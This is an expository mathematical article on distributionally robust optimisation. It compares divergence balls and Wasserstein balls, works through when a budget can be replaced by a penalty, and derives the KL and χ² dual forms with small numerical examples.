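# Divergence balls and Wasserstein balls in distributionally robust learning, and their penalised forms

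## What does it mean to be robust to every distribution near the data?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for choosing a model's parameters, or making some other decision, when the probability distribution of the data is uncertain. It minimises the largest expected loss over a set of distributions, whereas ordinary methods minimise the expected loss under a single distribution. DRO originated in statistics, operations research and control theory. Machine learning researchers use it to limit overfitting and to train models that withstand manipulated inputs.

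Ordinary training starts from N examples z₁, …, z_N and a loss ℓ(θ; z), which measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z. Training looks for the θ with the smallest average loss:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

The average above is the expected loss E_P̂[ℓ(θ; z)] under the distribution P̂ that gives each of the N training examples weight 1/N. The goal is a low expected loss under the unknown distribution P that produced the sample, but the θ that does best on the sample does so partly by fitting its chance features. Statisticians call this overfitting, and operations researchers usually call it the optimizer's curse. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that the problem tends to be worst when N is small and further samples are expensive. The model may also later be used on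 data from a distribution other than P, and more samples from P would not fix that.

DRO replaces the average with a worst case:

minimise over θ: max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)], where U = {Q : D(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ}

Here D measures how far Q is from P̂, and ρ is a budget. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because in some problems no distribution attains it. U is the uncertainty set, which many papers call the "ambiguity set". Its centre, P̂, is the reference distribution. By convention, an adversary who knows θ performs the inner maximisation by picking the most damaging Q within the budget.

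When ρ = 0, U contains only P̂ and the problem reduces to ordinary training. At the other extreme, U contains every distribution on the space of possible examples. The adversary then puts all the probability on the worst z, and the problem becomes classical robust optimisation, which minimises the largest loss at any point. Between these extremes, the choice of D determines what the adversary can do.

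### From moments to distances

The first uncertainty sets were defined by moments, such as the mean and variance, rather than by a distance. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before learning the demand. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order that does best in the worst case over all distributions with those two values. These moment sets dominated the early literature.

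The weakness of sets defined by moments is that very different distributions can share the same moments. A fair coin that pays +1 or −1 has mean 0 and variance 1. So does a gamble that pays nothing 99% of the time and +10 or −10 with probability 0.5% each. A set that fixes only the mean and variance at these values contains both, even after a million coin tosses have ruled out the gamble.

A set built around the data avoids this, since it can shrink as evidence accumulates. In *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013) treated the unknown as a vector of probabilities and showed that balls in φ-divergence arise naturally as confidence sets for it. El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry had already used a ball in one such divergence, Kullback-Leibler, in 2003, for a normally distributed reference. Kuhn and colleagues credit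 Pflug and Wozabal with the first study of balls in Wasserstein distance, in 2007, for random quantities with finitely many possible values. For continuous quantities, the methods known at the time relied on global optimisation, which required heavy computation and did not guarantee finding the optimum. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (journal version 2018) removed that obstacle for a large class of losses by showing that the worst case equals the value of a finite convex program.

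### φ-divergences

Suppose Q puts probability only on points where P̂ does. At each such point form the ratio s of Q's probability to P̂'s. The φ-divergence is the average, under P̂, of a convex function φ of that ratio:

D_φ(Q, P̂) = E_P̂[φ(dQ/dP̂)], with φ(1) = 0

The ratios average to 1 under P̂ and φ is convex, so the divergence is at least φ(1) = 0, and it equals 0 when Q = P̂. For example, if three training examples each have weight 1/3 under P̂ and Q gives them weights 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the ratios are 2, ½ and ½, and the χ² divergence is (1 + ¼ + ¼)/3 = 0.5. The table gives the values for the other two standard choices of φ and for the most extreme reweighting, which puts all the weight on one example.

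| Divergence | φ(s) for s ≥ 0 | φ(s)/s as s grows | Q = (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | Q = (1, 0, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | s log s − s + 1 | unbounded | 0.231 | 1.099 |
| χ² (Pearson) | (s − 1)² | unbounded | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of s − 1 | tends to ½ | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The last column also gives the budget at which each ball stops growing. Once ρ reaches log 3 ≈ 1.099, the KL ball contains every possible reweighting of the three examples. For N examples, the corresponding budgets are log N for KL, N − 1 for χ² and 1 − 1/N for total variation.

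The middle column determines whether Q may put probability on a point outside the sample. Suppose P̂ gives such a point a small weight ε and Q gives it weight m. The point contributes εφ(m/ε) to the divergence, which tends to m times the limit of φ(s)/s as s grows when ε goes to zero. For KL and χ² that limit is infinite, so any Q with a finite divergence puts all its probability on the sample. For total variation the limit is ½. Moving a share m of the probability from the sample to new points therefore adds m to the divergence, half from the removal and half from the arrival, however far away the new points are. Kuhn and colleagues note that most work on total variation rules this out by requiring Q to put mass only where P̂ does. Below, "divergence ball" means a ball with that restriction, which holds automatically for KL and χ².

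The order of the arguments also matters. The reverse divergence, KL(P̂, Q), is the φ-divergence with φ(s) = −log s + s − 1. Its growth rate is 1, so a reverse-KL ball includes distributions that put mass on new points, and the divergence does not depend on how far those points are from the data. Every distribution in the ball must still give each training example positive probability.

Every later formula for a divergence ball uses the convex conjugate of φ, defined as φ*(t) = sup over s of [ts − φ(s)]. If t is the reward per unit of the ratio s, and φ(s) is the penalty for choosing s, then φ*(t) is the largest net gain. For KL, the derivative t − log s vanishes at s = eᵗ, which gives φ*(t) = eᵗ − 1. For χ², the conjugate is t + t²/4 when t ≥ −2, and −1 below that. An adversary with no fixed limit on divergence, but a penalty of λ per unit of it, faces this same trade-off at each example.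 The next section covers this penalised form of the problem.

### Transport cost and Wasserstein distance

The other family of distances measures how far probability mass must move to turn P̂ into Q. A coupling is a plan for moving it, formally a joint distribution of a starting point z₀ and an end point z, where z₀ has distribution P̂ and z has distribution Q. Moving a unit of mass from z₀ to z has cost c(z, z₀), which is zero when z = z₀. The transport cost between P̂ and Q is the smallest expected cost over all couplings.

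Let P̂ put half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and let Q put half at 0 and half at 3. One coupling leaves the mass at 0 in place and moves the mass at 1 to 3. With c equal to distance, this costs ½ × 2 = 1. Another coupling moves the mass at 0 to 3 and the mass at 1 to 0, which costs 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. All other couplings are mixtures of these two, so the transport cost is 1. With squared distance, the two couplings cost 2 and 5, so the transport cost is 2.

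When c is a distance raised to the power p, the p-th root of the transport cost is the Wasserstein distance of order p. In the example, this distance is 1 for p = 1 and √2 ≈ 1.41 for p = 2. Some papers state the size of the ball before taking the root and others after, and Kuhn and colleagues use r for both. Here ρ is always a budget in transport cost and r a radius in Wasserstein distance, so ρ = rᵖ. The difference is easy to overlook and large in practice. For p = 2, a radius of 0.1 is a budget of 0.01.

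The order p also determines how far the adversary can move a given share of the mass. With r = 0.1 and p = 2, the adversary can move all the mass by 0.1, or 1% of it by 1. With the same radius and p = 1, it can move that 1% by 10. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with p = 1 in which the worst case is infinite for every positive radius. All the data are at 0 and the loss is z². The adversary moves a share r/d of the mass to a point at distance d. The Wasserstein distance is r whatever d is, but the expected loss is (r/d) × d² = rd, which grows without limit as d does. With p = 2, the adversary can move only a share r²/d² that far, so the expected loss stays at r². For a loss that grows quadratically, the transport cost must therefore grow at least as fast to keep the worst case finite.

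### Reweighting against moving

The two kinds of ball differ most plainly on a small classification problem. There are three training examples, each with a single input x and a label:

- A at x = −1, label 0
- B at x = 0.2, label 1
- C at x = 2, label 1

The model predicts label 1 when x exceeds a threshold t, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The transport cost is the distance between inputs if their labels match and infinite otherwise, so the labels stay fixed. The table compares two thresholds under a KL ball with ρ = 0.231 and a Wasserstein ball of order 1 with r = 0.067.

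| Threshold | Error on the sample | Worst case, KL ball | Worst case, Wasserstein ball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| t = 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.378 |

With t = 0, the model classifies all three examples correctly. Reweighting them leaves the error rate at zero, so the worst-case error rate over a KL ball of any size is zero. But B is only 0.2 from the threshold. Moving its third of the mass to x = 0 shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067, exactly the radius. This raises the error rate to one third, with all the errors at an input that doesn't appear in the data.

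With t = 0.5, the model misclassifies B. The KL adversary raises B's weight from 1/3 to 2/3, as in the earlier table, which doubles the error. The Wasserstein adversary can't add error by moving B, which is already misclassified, so it has to move mass from A or C across the threshold. Both are 1.5 away, and the budget is only enough to move 0.067/1.5 ≈ 4.4% of the mass that far, so the error rises only slightly.

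If these two thresholds were the only candidates, ordinary training and DRO with the KL ball would both choose t = 0. DRO with the Wasserstein ball would too, but only narrowly (0.333 against 0.378), and its worst case for t = 0 at least reflects that B is close to the edge. The two budgets are not on a common scale, so the sizes of the two worst cases within a row can't be meaningfully compared. A Wasserstein radius has the units of x, so measuring x in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the radius by 100 but leaves the KL budget unchanged.

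The same contrast holds for larger samples. Work cited by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn shows that the worst case over a divergence ball depends only on the distribution of loss values under P̂. The worst case over a Wasserstein ball also depends on where the examples lie and how the loss behaves between them. The restriction to reweighting is severe because P̂ is a finite sample. Around a reference distribution with a density, such as a fitted Gaussian, reweighting can raise the probability of any region that the density covers.

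If the true distribution P has a density, it gives zero probability to any finite set of points, so no KL ball around the sample contains it, however large the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn reach the same conclusion by noting that every member of a KL ball must give positive probability to each training example. That is true for the reverse divergence, KL(P̂, Q). Under the order used here, KL(Q, P̂), a member can drop training examples but cannot add new points, so P is still excluded. A Wasserstein ball contains both continuous and discrete distributions, so with a suitable radius it can serve as a confidence set for P. Divergence balls can still be useful for inference, because a worst-case loss can bound the true expected loss even when P is outside the ball.

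### Adversarial examples and pointwise training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually on purpose, so that the model errs. Moving point B from 0.2 to 0 is a one-dimensional case. In image classification, the change is typically a small adjustment to many pixels that leaves the picture looking the same to a person. "Slightly" usually means that some norm of the change, such as the largest change to any one pixel, is within a set bound. Adversarial examples differ from unusual data because they are found by searching for a change that raises a particular model's loss.

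Pointwise adversarial training builds that search into the training objective. For each example, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, it finds the worst perturbation δᵢ of size at most r, and it then minimises the average of the resulting losses:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Pointwise perturbation lets each example move by at most r, and movement that one example doesn't use can't be transferred to another. A Wasserstein ball of order 1 limits only the average movement to r, so some examples can move further if others move less. In the small data set with t = 0 and r = 0.2, pointwise perturbation can push only B over the threshold, for an error rate of 0.333. The Wasserstein adversary uses 0.067 of the 0.2 to move B and the remaining 0.133 to move 13.3% of the total mass from A across a distance of 1, so the worst-case error rate is 0.467. At equal r, the Wasserstein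 adversary is always at least as strong as the pointwise one, because perturbations that each stay within r also average at most r. Pointwise training is also a Wasserstein problem, but with a ball of infinite order, in which the distance between two distributions is the longest single move that the best coupling requires.

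## When can the ball be replaced by a penalty?

A ball limits how far the adversary's distribution can be from the reference distribution, measured by divergence or transport cost. The penalised form removes this limit and instead subtracts λ times the divergence or transport cost from the adversary's objective. It is usually easier to compute with, and papers often treat the two forms as interchangeable, which is correct for a fixed model apart from some edge cases. When the model is also being optimised, every solution of the ball problem still solves a penalty problem, but a solution of the penalty problem may not solve any ball problem.

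### A fixed model

Fix θ, and let D(Q, P̂) be either a φ-divergence or a transport cost. Define

V(ρ) = sup of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] over all Q with D(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ

G(λ) = sup of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] − λD(Q, P̂) over all Q

V is the worst case in the ball and G is the penalised worst case. Assume that V is finite.

V is concave in ρ, so successive equal increases in ρ raise the worst-case expected loss by the same amount or less each time. Take Q₁ and Q₂ whose values of D are at most ρ₁ and ρ₂, and mix them with weights t and 1 − t. Since D is convex in Q, its value at the mixture is at most tρ₁ + (1 − t)ρ₂. The mixture's expected loss is the weighted average of the two expected losses. If Q₁ and Q₂ attain the worst-case losses V(ρ₁) and V(ρ₂), then V(tρ₁ + (1 − t)ρ₂) ≥ tV(ρ₁) + (1 − t)V(ρ₂).

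This step works for transport cost but not for Wasserstein distance of order p > 1, because taking the root destroys the convexity. In the earlier example with all the data at 0, loss z² and p = 2, the worst case is r², which is linear in ρ = r² but strictly convex in r. The penalty below therefore uses the transport cost without the root.

**G(λ) is the supremum over ρ ≥ 0 of V(ρ) − λρ.** The adversary can first choose a discrepancy ρ from the reference distribution and then find the most damaging Q at that discrepancy. A Q with discrepancy exactly ρ has a penalised value of at most V(ρ) − λρ, so G(λ) can't exceed the supremum. Conversely, any Q in the ball that defines V(ρ) has a penalty of at most λρ, so G(λ) ≥ V(ρ) − λρ for every ρ.

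**V(ρ) is the infimum over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + G(λ), for ρ > 0.** The last inequality rearranges to V(ρ) ≤ λρ + G(λ), which holds for every λ. To find a λ that gives equality, use concavity. Some straight line touches V at ρ and lies on or above it everywhere else. Its slope λ* is at least 0, because a larger budget never hurts the adversary. So for every s ≥ 0,

V(s) ≤ V(ρ) + λ*(s − ρ), or equivalently V(s) − λ*s ≤ V(ρ) − λ*ρ

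The largest value of the left side over s is G(λ*), so G(λ*) = V(ρ) − λ*ρ, as required. This λ* is the Lagrange multiplier of the budget, the rate at which the worst-case value V(ρ) rises with ρ. At ρ = 0 the curve V can be infinitely steep, in which case no finite λ attains the infimum.

Kuhn and colleagues base their duality theory on the same two facts. The optimal value of a convex problem is convex in the problem's parameters, and the Fenchel-Moreau theorem recovers a convex function from its conjugate in the interior of its domain. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, state the result for transport costs with any continuous loss and cost. The loss doesn't have to be convex in θ or z, so the result covers a neural network with frozen weights.

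### Training the model

Now let θ vary, and write V(θ, ρ) and G(θ, λ). Substituting the last formula into the ball problem gives

min over θ of V(θ, ρ) = min over θ and λ ≥ 0 of λρ + G(θ, λ)

Both variables on the right are minimised, so their order doesn't matter. Suppose θ* solves the ball problem at ρ, and λ* attains the infimum for θ*. Then for any other θ,

λ*ρ + G(θ*, λ*) = V(θ*, ρ) ≤ V(θ, ρ) ≤ λ*ρ + G(θ, λ*)

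Subtracting λ*ρ from both ends shows that θ* also minimises G(θ, λ*). Therefore, every ball solution with an attained multiplier solves the penalty problem at that multiplier, even if the loss is non-convex.

Conversely, if the loss is convex in θ and the permitted values of θ form a convex set, then a θ̂ that minimises G(θ, λ) at a given λ also solves the ball problem for some ρ, under mild technical conditions. Let h(θ, ρ) = V(θ, ρ) − λρ. This is convex in θ, because V is a maximum of averages of convex functions, and concave in ρ. The penalty problem minimises over θ the maximum of h over ρ. If the technical conditions hold (it is enough that h is continuous and that only a bounded range of ρ matters), the minimum and maximum can be swapped by the minimax theorem, and there is a ρ̂ at which θ̂ minimises h(θ, ρ̂). Since λρ̂ doesn't depend on θ, θ̂ also minimises V(θ, ρ̂), which is the ball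 problem at ρ̂.

Economists found the same asymmetry in a different setting. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) studies someone who controls a process over time and fears that their model of it is slightly wrong, where relative entropy (KL divergence) measures the error. The paper proves that a solution to the constraint problem always solves some penalty problem. To prove the converse, it assumes that the maximum and minimum can be swapped, and it warns that without this assumption a penalty solution may not match any constraint problem. *On the regularized risk of distributionally robust learning over deep neural networks* (2021) likewise finds the two problems equivalent under convexity assumptions and warns that without them they "may very well be different". The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so the guarantee does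 not cover most of the models to which people now apply these methods.

### A penalty solution that no ball selects

Three models and two equally likely examples are enough to show the failure. On the two examples, model A has losses 3 and 3, model B has 1.7 and 3.7, and model C has 0 and 4. The divergence is χ², with φ(s) = (s − 1)².

The adversary raises the weight of the example with the larger loss from ½ to (1 + a)/2, with a between 0 and 1. The density ratios are then 1 + a and 1 − a, so the divergence is a². The expected loss rises by a times half the gap between the two losses. With a budget ρ ≤ 1, the adversary sets a = √ρ, and the worst-case expected losses are 3 for A, 2.7 + √ρ for B and 2 + 2√ρ for C. With a penalty λ = 1 instead of a budget, the adversary maximises the expected loss minus a², which gives a = 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C.

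| Model | Penalised value, λ = 1 | Divergence spent, λ = 1 | Ball, ρ = 0.04 | Ball, ρ = 0.25 | Ball, ρ = 0.64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (3, 3) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B (1.7, 3.7) | 2.95 | 0.25 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| C (0, 4) | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.6 |

B is the best choice under the penalty but not for any ball. It does at least as well as A only if √ρ ≤ 0.3, and at least as well as C only if √ρ ≥ 0.7, so it can't match both. C is best when ρ is below 0.25, and A is best when ρ is above it. For ρ > 1 the ball has stopped growing, and the worst-case losses are 3 for A, 3.7 for B and 4 for C.

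This is consistent with the theorem that ball solutions solve penalty problems. When C wins in the ball, its multiplier is 1/√ρ, which is above 2. A's multiplier is always 0, because a larger budget can't raise a constant loss. At the crossover, ρ = 0.25, C's multiplier is 2 and A's is 0. The theorem therefore doesn't cover λ = 1, since no winner in any ball has a multiplier strictly between 0 and 2.

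If the loss were convex in θ and the parameter set convex, there would be a model halfway between A and C with losses of at most 1.5 and 3.5. It would have lower loss than B on both examples, so B is the best penalised model only because no such model is available. If the halfway model's losses were exactly 1.5 and 3.5, its penalised value at λ = 1 would be 2.75, with the adversary using a divergence of 0.25. In the ball with ρ = 0.25, it would tie with A and C at 3, so the best penalised model would also be a solution in a ball.

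### The implied radius

The implied radius is the divergence or transport cost between the reference distribution and the one the adversary chooses at a given λ and θ. It is in the units of ρ, with no root taken. At λ = 1, it is 0 for model A, 0.25 for B and 1 for C. The penalised form therefore compares each model's performance in a ball with that model's implied radius, after deducting the penalty, whereas a fixed budget compares all models in the same ball.

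In the example, the implied radius is h²/(4λ²), capped at 1, where h is half the gap between the losses. Doubling the gap therefore quadruples the radius, up to that cap. If λ is fixed, the ball shrinks as training evens out the losses.

For transport costs, Sinha and colleagues compute the implied radius by solving the penalised problem at each training example and averaging the costs of the resulting moves. The penalised value G(θ, λ) gives the bound V(θ, ρ) ≤ λρ + G(θ, λ) at every ρ, and the bound is exact at the implied radius. For model B with λ = 1, the bound is ρ + 2.95. At the implied radius, ρ = 0.25, this equals the worst case of 3.2. At ρ = 0.04 the bound is 2.99 and the worst case is 2.9, and at ρ = 0.64 they are 3.59 and 3.5.

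*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) converts a penalised measure of risk into a constrained one. The radius in its equivalence result depends explicitly on the random payoff being evaluated. A learning agent's payoff changes with its policy, so a fixed penalty doesn't correspond to one fixed ball throughout learning.

A given λ doesn't always have a single implied radius either. Hansen and colleagues note that one penalty can match several budgets, and one budget several penalties. As an extreme case, suppose the loss is 2z on the whole real line and the transport cost is the distance moved. Each unit of budget then adds exactly 2 to the expected loss, however large the budget already is. If λ is above 2, the adversary doesn't move at all, and if λ is below 2, the penalised value is infinite. At λ = 2, every radius is an implied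 radius. A designer can therefore get a moderate amount of robustness here by choosing ρ, but not by choosing λ.

### Constraint and multiplier preferences

In economics, Hansen and Sargent treat the two forms as different attitudes to uncertainty. Their paper *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?* (2001) considers a person who ranks plans for future consumption but doesn't fully trust a baseline model of the economy. Under constraint preferences, the person judges each plan by its worst expected utility over all models within a fixed relative entropy of the baseline. Under multiplier preferences, any model is allowed, but departures from the baseline carry a fixed penalty per unit of relative entropy. The two generally rank plans differently, because the penalty rate that reproduces a given entropy depends on the plan. Among the three models, A and C tie for first and B is last in the ball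 with ρ = 0.25, but B is first and A and C tie for last under the penalty with λ = 1.

In their lecture slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences*, Hansen and Sargent (2016) say that the constraint version is the one they care about, though it is harder to solve directly. Their reason is that relative entropy is closely linked to how well two models can be told apart using data, which gives a way to justify a particular budget. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) does this with detection error probabilities, which measure the chance that a statistician with a sample of realistic length would pick the wrong one of two models. A penalty can't be interpreted in a comparable way without knowing the utility function and the available plans.

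The same is true in machine learning, because λ has units of loss. If we multiply every loss in the three-model example by 10, the winner in each ball stays the same. But λ = 1 now has the effect that λ = 0.1 had before, so the winner under the penalty changes from B to A.

Multiplier preferences have the advantage of being consistent from one date to the next by construction, whereas constraint preferences require keeping track of how much entropy is still allowed.

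### Fixing λ, fixing ρ, or keeping both

**One approach is to fix λ and minimise G(θ, λ) over θ.** Sinha and colleagues do this for a transport cost. They give up a prescribed ρ because, for smooth losses, a large enough λ makes the adversary's problem concave and so easy to solve. *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) does the same for φ-divergences. It calls the two formulations equivalent "from a Lagrangian perspective" and trains the penalised one because the dual of the constrained problem is sometimes hard to solve. That practical reason is sound, but the equivalence holds in full only for a fixed θ or a convex loss, and the paper is about non-convex losses.

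The usual remedy is to tune λ until the implied radius equals the desired budget. In their slides, Hansen and Sargent fix the penalty, solve the problem, compute the implied entropy, and try another penalty if the entropy isn't the target. Some search of this kind is normally unavoidable. *Robust Utility Maximization with Intractable Claims under Distributional Ambiguity* (2025) explains that each penalty weight yields a radius through the adversary's solution, but there is generally no explicit formula for the weight that yields a prescribed radius.

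Choosing λ so that the implied radius equals the target ρ gives the right multiplier for a fixed plan or model, but it can select the wrong model when training with a non-convex loss. In the three-model example with ρ = 0.5, the penalty problem at λ = √2 ≈ 1.41 selects C, whose implied radius is exactly 0.5. But over the ball of radius 0.5, C has a worst case of 3.41, while A has a worst case of 3. Lowering λ never reduces the implied radius for a single model, but it can when the selected model changes. In the example, the selection switches from C to B as λ falls past 1.07, and the implied radius drops from 0.87 to 0.22.

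These failures concern the best model overall, which gradient training of a neural network isn't guaranteed to find anyway. A weaker correspondence still holds between stationary points. The gradient of G with respect to θ is the gradient of the expected loss under the worst-case distribution, with that distribution held fixed. The same distribution is also a worst case in the ball at the implied radius. If it is the only one there and the loss is smooth, a stationary point of the penalised problem is also a stationary point of the ball problem at that radius, though not necessarily a local minimum of the ball problem.

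Minimising λρ + G(θ, λ) over θ and λ together, with ρ fixed, solves the ball problem itself. This requires no convexity assumption and adds only one scalar variable. The difficulty is computational, since λ may approach zero during training, and the penalised objective can lose its smoothness there. Algorithms for large data sets and non-convex losses arrived fairly late. *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (2022) provides them for KL balls. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) provides them for the Cressie-Read family, a set of power-function divergences that includes χ², and notes that an earlier method for the penalised problem doesn't extend to the constrained one.

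**Keep both a limit and a penalty.** The adversary pays λ per unit and may not spend more than ρ. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) derives a single dual for such objectives, in which the limit and the penalty may even use different divergences, φ and ψ:

min over η and ν ≥ 0 of E_P̂[(νφ + λψ)*(ℓ(θ; z) − η)] + η + νρ

The star denotes the convex conjugate from the previous section, ν is the multiplier on the limit, and η makes the adversary's probabilities sum to 1. Setting ψ = 0 gives the pure ball, and setting φ = 0 gives the pure penalty, which doesn't need ν. If the two divergences are the same, the total penalty coefficient is λ + ν. The fixed penalty λ keeps this coefficient above zero, and ν is positive only when the limit binds.

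*Duality of causal distributionally robust optimization* (2024) gives a counterpart for transport costs when the plan for moving mass cannot use future information. The adversary incurs a penalty L(x) for a total transport cost of x, where L is any non-decreasing convex function that starts at zero and eventually becomes infinite. If L is zero up to ρ and infinite beyond it, the penalty is a hard limit. If L rises with slope λ up to ρ and is infinite beyond it, the penalty combines this limit with a linear penalty.

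Adding a limit can change which model is best. With λ = 1 and a limit of 0.25, the adversary can no longer use a divergence of 1 against C, so C's value falls from 3 to 2.75. B stays at 2.95, so C is now better. The limit matters most for models with widely spread losses. Objectives that combine a penalty with a limit come up again below in the training of language models.

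## What does a divergence ball reduce to?

An adversary in a divergence ball chooses a new weight for every training example, so a million examples mean a million unknowns. Convex duality reduces these to two, the penalty weight λ and a second multiplier η. For the common choices of φ, the result is a short formula in the losses: a log-sum-exp for KL, the mean plus a variance term for χ², and averages of the largest losses for total variation and for a cap on the density ratio.

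This section uses the same four training examples throughout. Each has weight 0.25, and their losses are 0, 0, 0 and 4, so the mean loss is 1 and the variance is 3. Each adversary below has a budget just large enough to change the weights to 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which raises the expected loss to 1.6.

### The general dual

Let w be the density ratio dQ/dP̂ at an example. All expectations here are under P̂. The adversary maximises E[wℓ] subject to w ≥ 0, E[w] = 1 and E[φ(w)] ≤ ρ. Attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the divergence limit and a multiplier η, of either sign, to the condition that the probabilities sum to one:

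E[wℓ] + λ(ρ − E[φ(w)]) + η(1 − E[w]) = λρ + η + E[w(ℓ − η) − λφ(w)]

For any w that meets the constraints, the two added terms are at least zero, so this expression is at least E[wℓ]. Now drop the constraints on the average and the divergence, and let the adversary choose each w ≥ 0 separately. The largest value of w(ℓ − η) − λφ(w) at one example is λφ*((ℓ − η)/λ), by the definition of the convex conjugate. Every pair (λ, η) therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case, and the smallest of these bounds is exact:

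V(ρ) = inf over λ ≥ 0 and η of λρ + η + λE[φ*((ℓ − η)/λ)]

At λ = 0 the last term stands for its limit. Equality holds because the adversary's problem is convex and some w strictly satisfies the divergence constraint. *Emissions-Robust Portfolios* (2026) uses the simplest such point, w = 1 everywhere, which has zero divergence. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, credit this dual to Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, whose 2013 paper derived it for a reference distribution with finitely many possible values. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Shapiro extended the theory to general reference distributions in 2017.

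Holding λ fixed and leaving out λρ gives the penalised form:

G(λ) = inf over η of η + λE[φ*((ℓ − η)/λ)]

The multiplier η is a penalty on each unit of probability the adversary assigns. For χ² with λ = 2.5 and no such penalty, the adversary's best ratio at each example is 1 + ℓ/5, which gives 1, 1, 1 and 1.8. These average 1.2, so the "probabilities" sum to 1.2. Setting η = 1 lowers the ratios to 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6, which average 1. In their proof, Kuhn and colleagues let the total mass vary along with the budget, and η is the rate at which the worst case rises with the total mass, as λ is for the budget.

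Once λ and η are known, the worst-case ratio at each example is the derivative of φ* at (ℓ − η)/λ, wherever that derivative exists. The ratio never decreases as the loss rises, because φ* is convex. For KL and χ², the ratio equals 1 when ℓ = η, so examples gain weight if their loss is above η and lose weight if it is below.

### Kullback-Leibler: log-sum-exp

For KL, φ*(t) = eᵗ − 1, and the penalised form becomes the infimum over η of η − λ + λE[exp((ℓ − η)/λ)]. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives E[exp((ℓ − η)/λ)] = 1, so η = λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)]. The last two terms then cancel, which leaves

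- penalised form: G(λ) = λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)]
- ball form: V(ρ) = inf over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)]
- worst-case weights: proportional to exp(ℓ/λ)

The penalised form is a smooth function of the losses that lies between their mean and their maximum. It approaches the mean as λ grows and the maximum as λ falls to zero.

In the running example, let λ = 4/log 2 ≈ 5.77. Then exp(4/λ) = 2, so the fourth example gets twice the weight of each of the others, and the weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The penalised value is 5.77 × log(5/4) ≈ 1.288. These weights have a KL divergence of 0.054 from P̂. With ρ equal to this divergence, adding λρ ≈ 0.312 to the penalised value gives the worst case of 1.6.

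For a given small ρ, we can find λ by solving one equation. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) shows that βψ′(β) − ψ(β) = ρ has a single positive solution, where β = 1/λ and ψ(β) = log E[exp(βℓ)]. The left side is the KL divergence of the exponential weights, and it increases with β. The worst case is ψ′(β) at the solution.

In finance, the penalised form is known as the entropic risk measure and the ball form as the entropic value-at-risk. Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, applies both to a decision maker who pays for information and distrusts their own prior beliefs. He concludes that a KL adversary never reduces a state's probability to zero, while adversaries based on some other divergences can. Likewise, exponential weighting in training gives every example a positive weight, however small its loss.

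The exponential also makes KL sensitive to heavy tails when the reference distribution is not a finite sample. Lam assumes that E[exp(tℓ)] is finite for t near zero. A lognormal loss violates this assumption because E[exp(ℓ/λ)] is infinite for every λ. The worst case is therefore infinite in a KL ball of any positive radius, even though the loss has finite mean and variance. The χ² worst case stays finite for the same loss.

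Kuhn and colleagues attribute two exact KL results to Hu and Hong (2013). First, if the loss is linear and the reference distribution is Gaussian, the worst-case distribution is also Gaussian, with the same covariance and a shifted mean, and the worst-case expected loss is the mean loss plus √(2ρ·Var). Second, requiring the probability of a bad event to stay below a limit for every distribution in a KL ball is the same as imposing a stricter limit under P̂ alone. In the four-loss example with ρ ≈ 0.054, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad outcome from 0.25 to 0.4, so a limit of 0.4 throughout the ball amounts to a limit of 0.25 under P̂.

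### χ²: the mean plus a variance term

For φ(s) = (s − 1)², the conjugate is t + t²/4 as long as t ≥ −2. If every (ℓ − η)/λ lies in that range, the penalised objective is

η + E[ℓ − η] + E[(ℓ − η)²]/(4λ)

The first two terms add up to the mean loss. The third is smallest when η is the mean loss, and E[(ℓ − η)²] is then the variance. Adding λρ and minimising over λ gives λ = ½√(Var/ρ), and so

- penalised form: G(λ) = E[ℓ] + Var(ℓ)/(4λ)
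- ball form: V(ρ) = E[ℓ] + √(ρ·Var(ℓ))
- worst-case ratio: 1 + (ℓ − E[ℓ])/(2λ)

The penalised form adds a multiple of the variance to the mean loss, and the ball form adds a multiple of the standard deviation. In the example, ρ = 0.12 gives λ = ½√(3/0.12) = 2.5. The penalised value is then 1 + 3/10 = 1.3, and the worst case over the ball is 1 + √0.36 = 1.6. The ratios are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6, as before.

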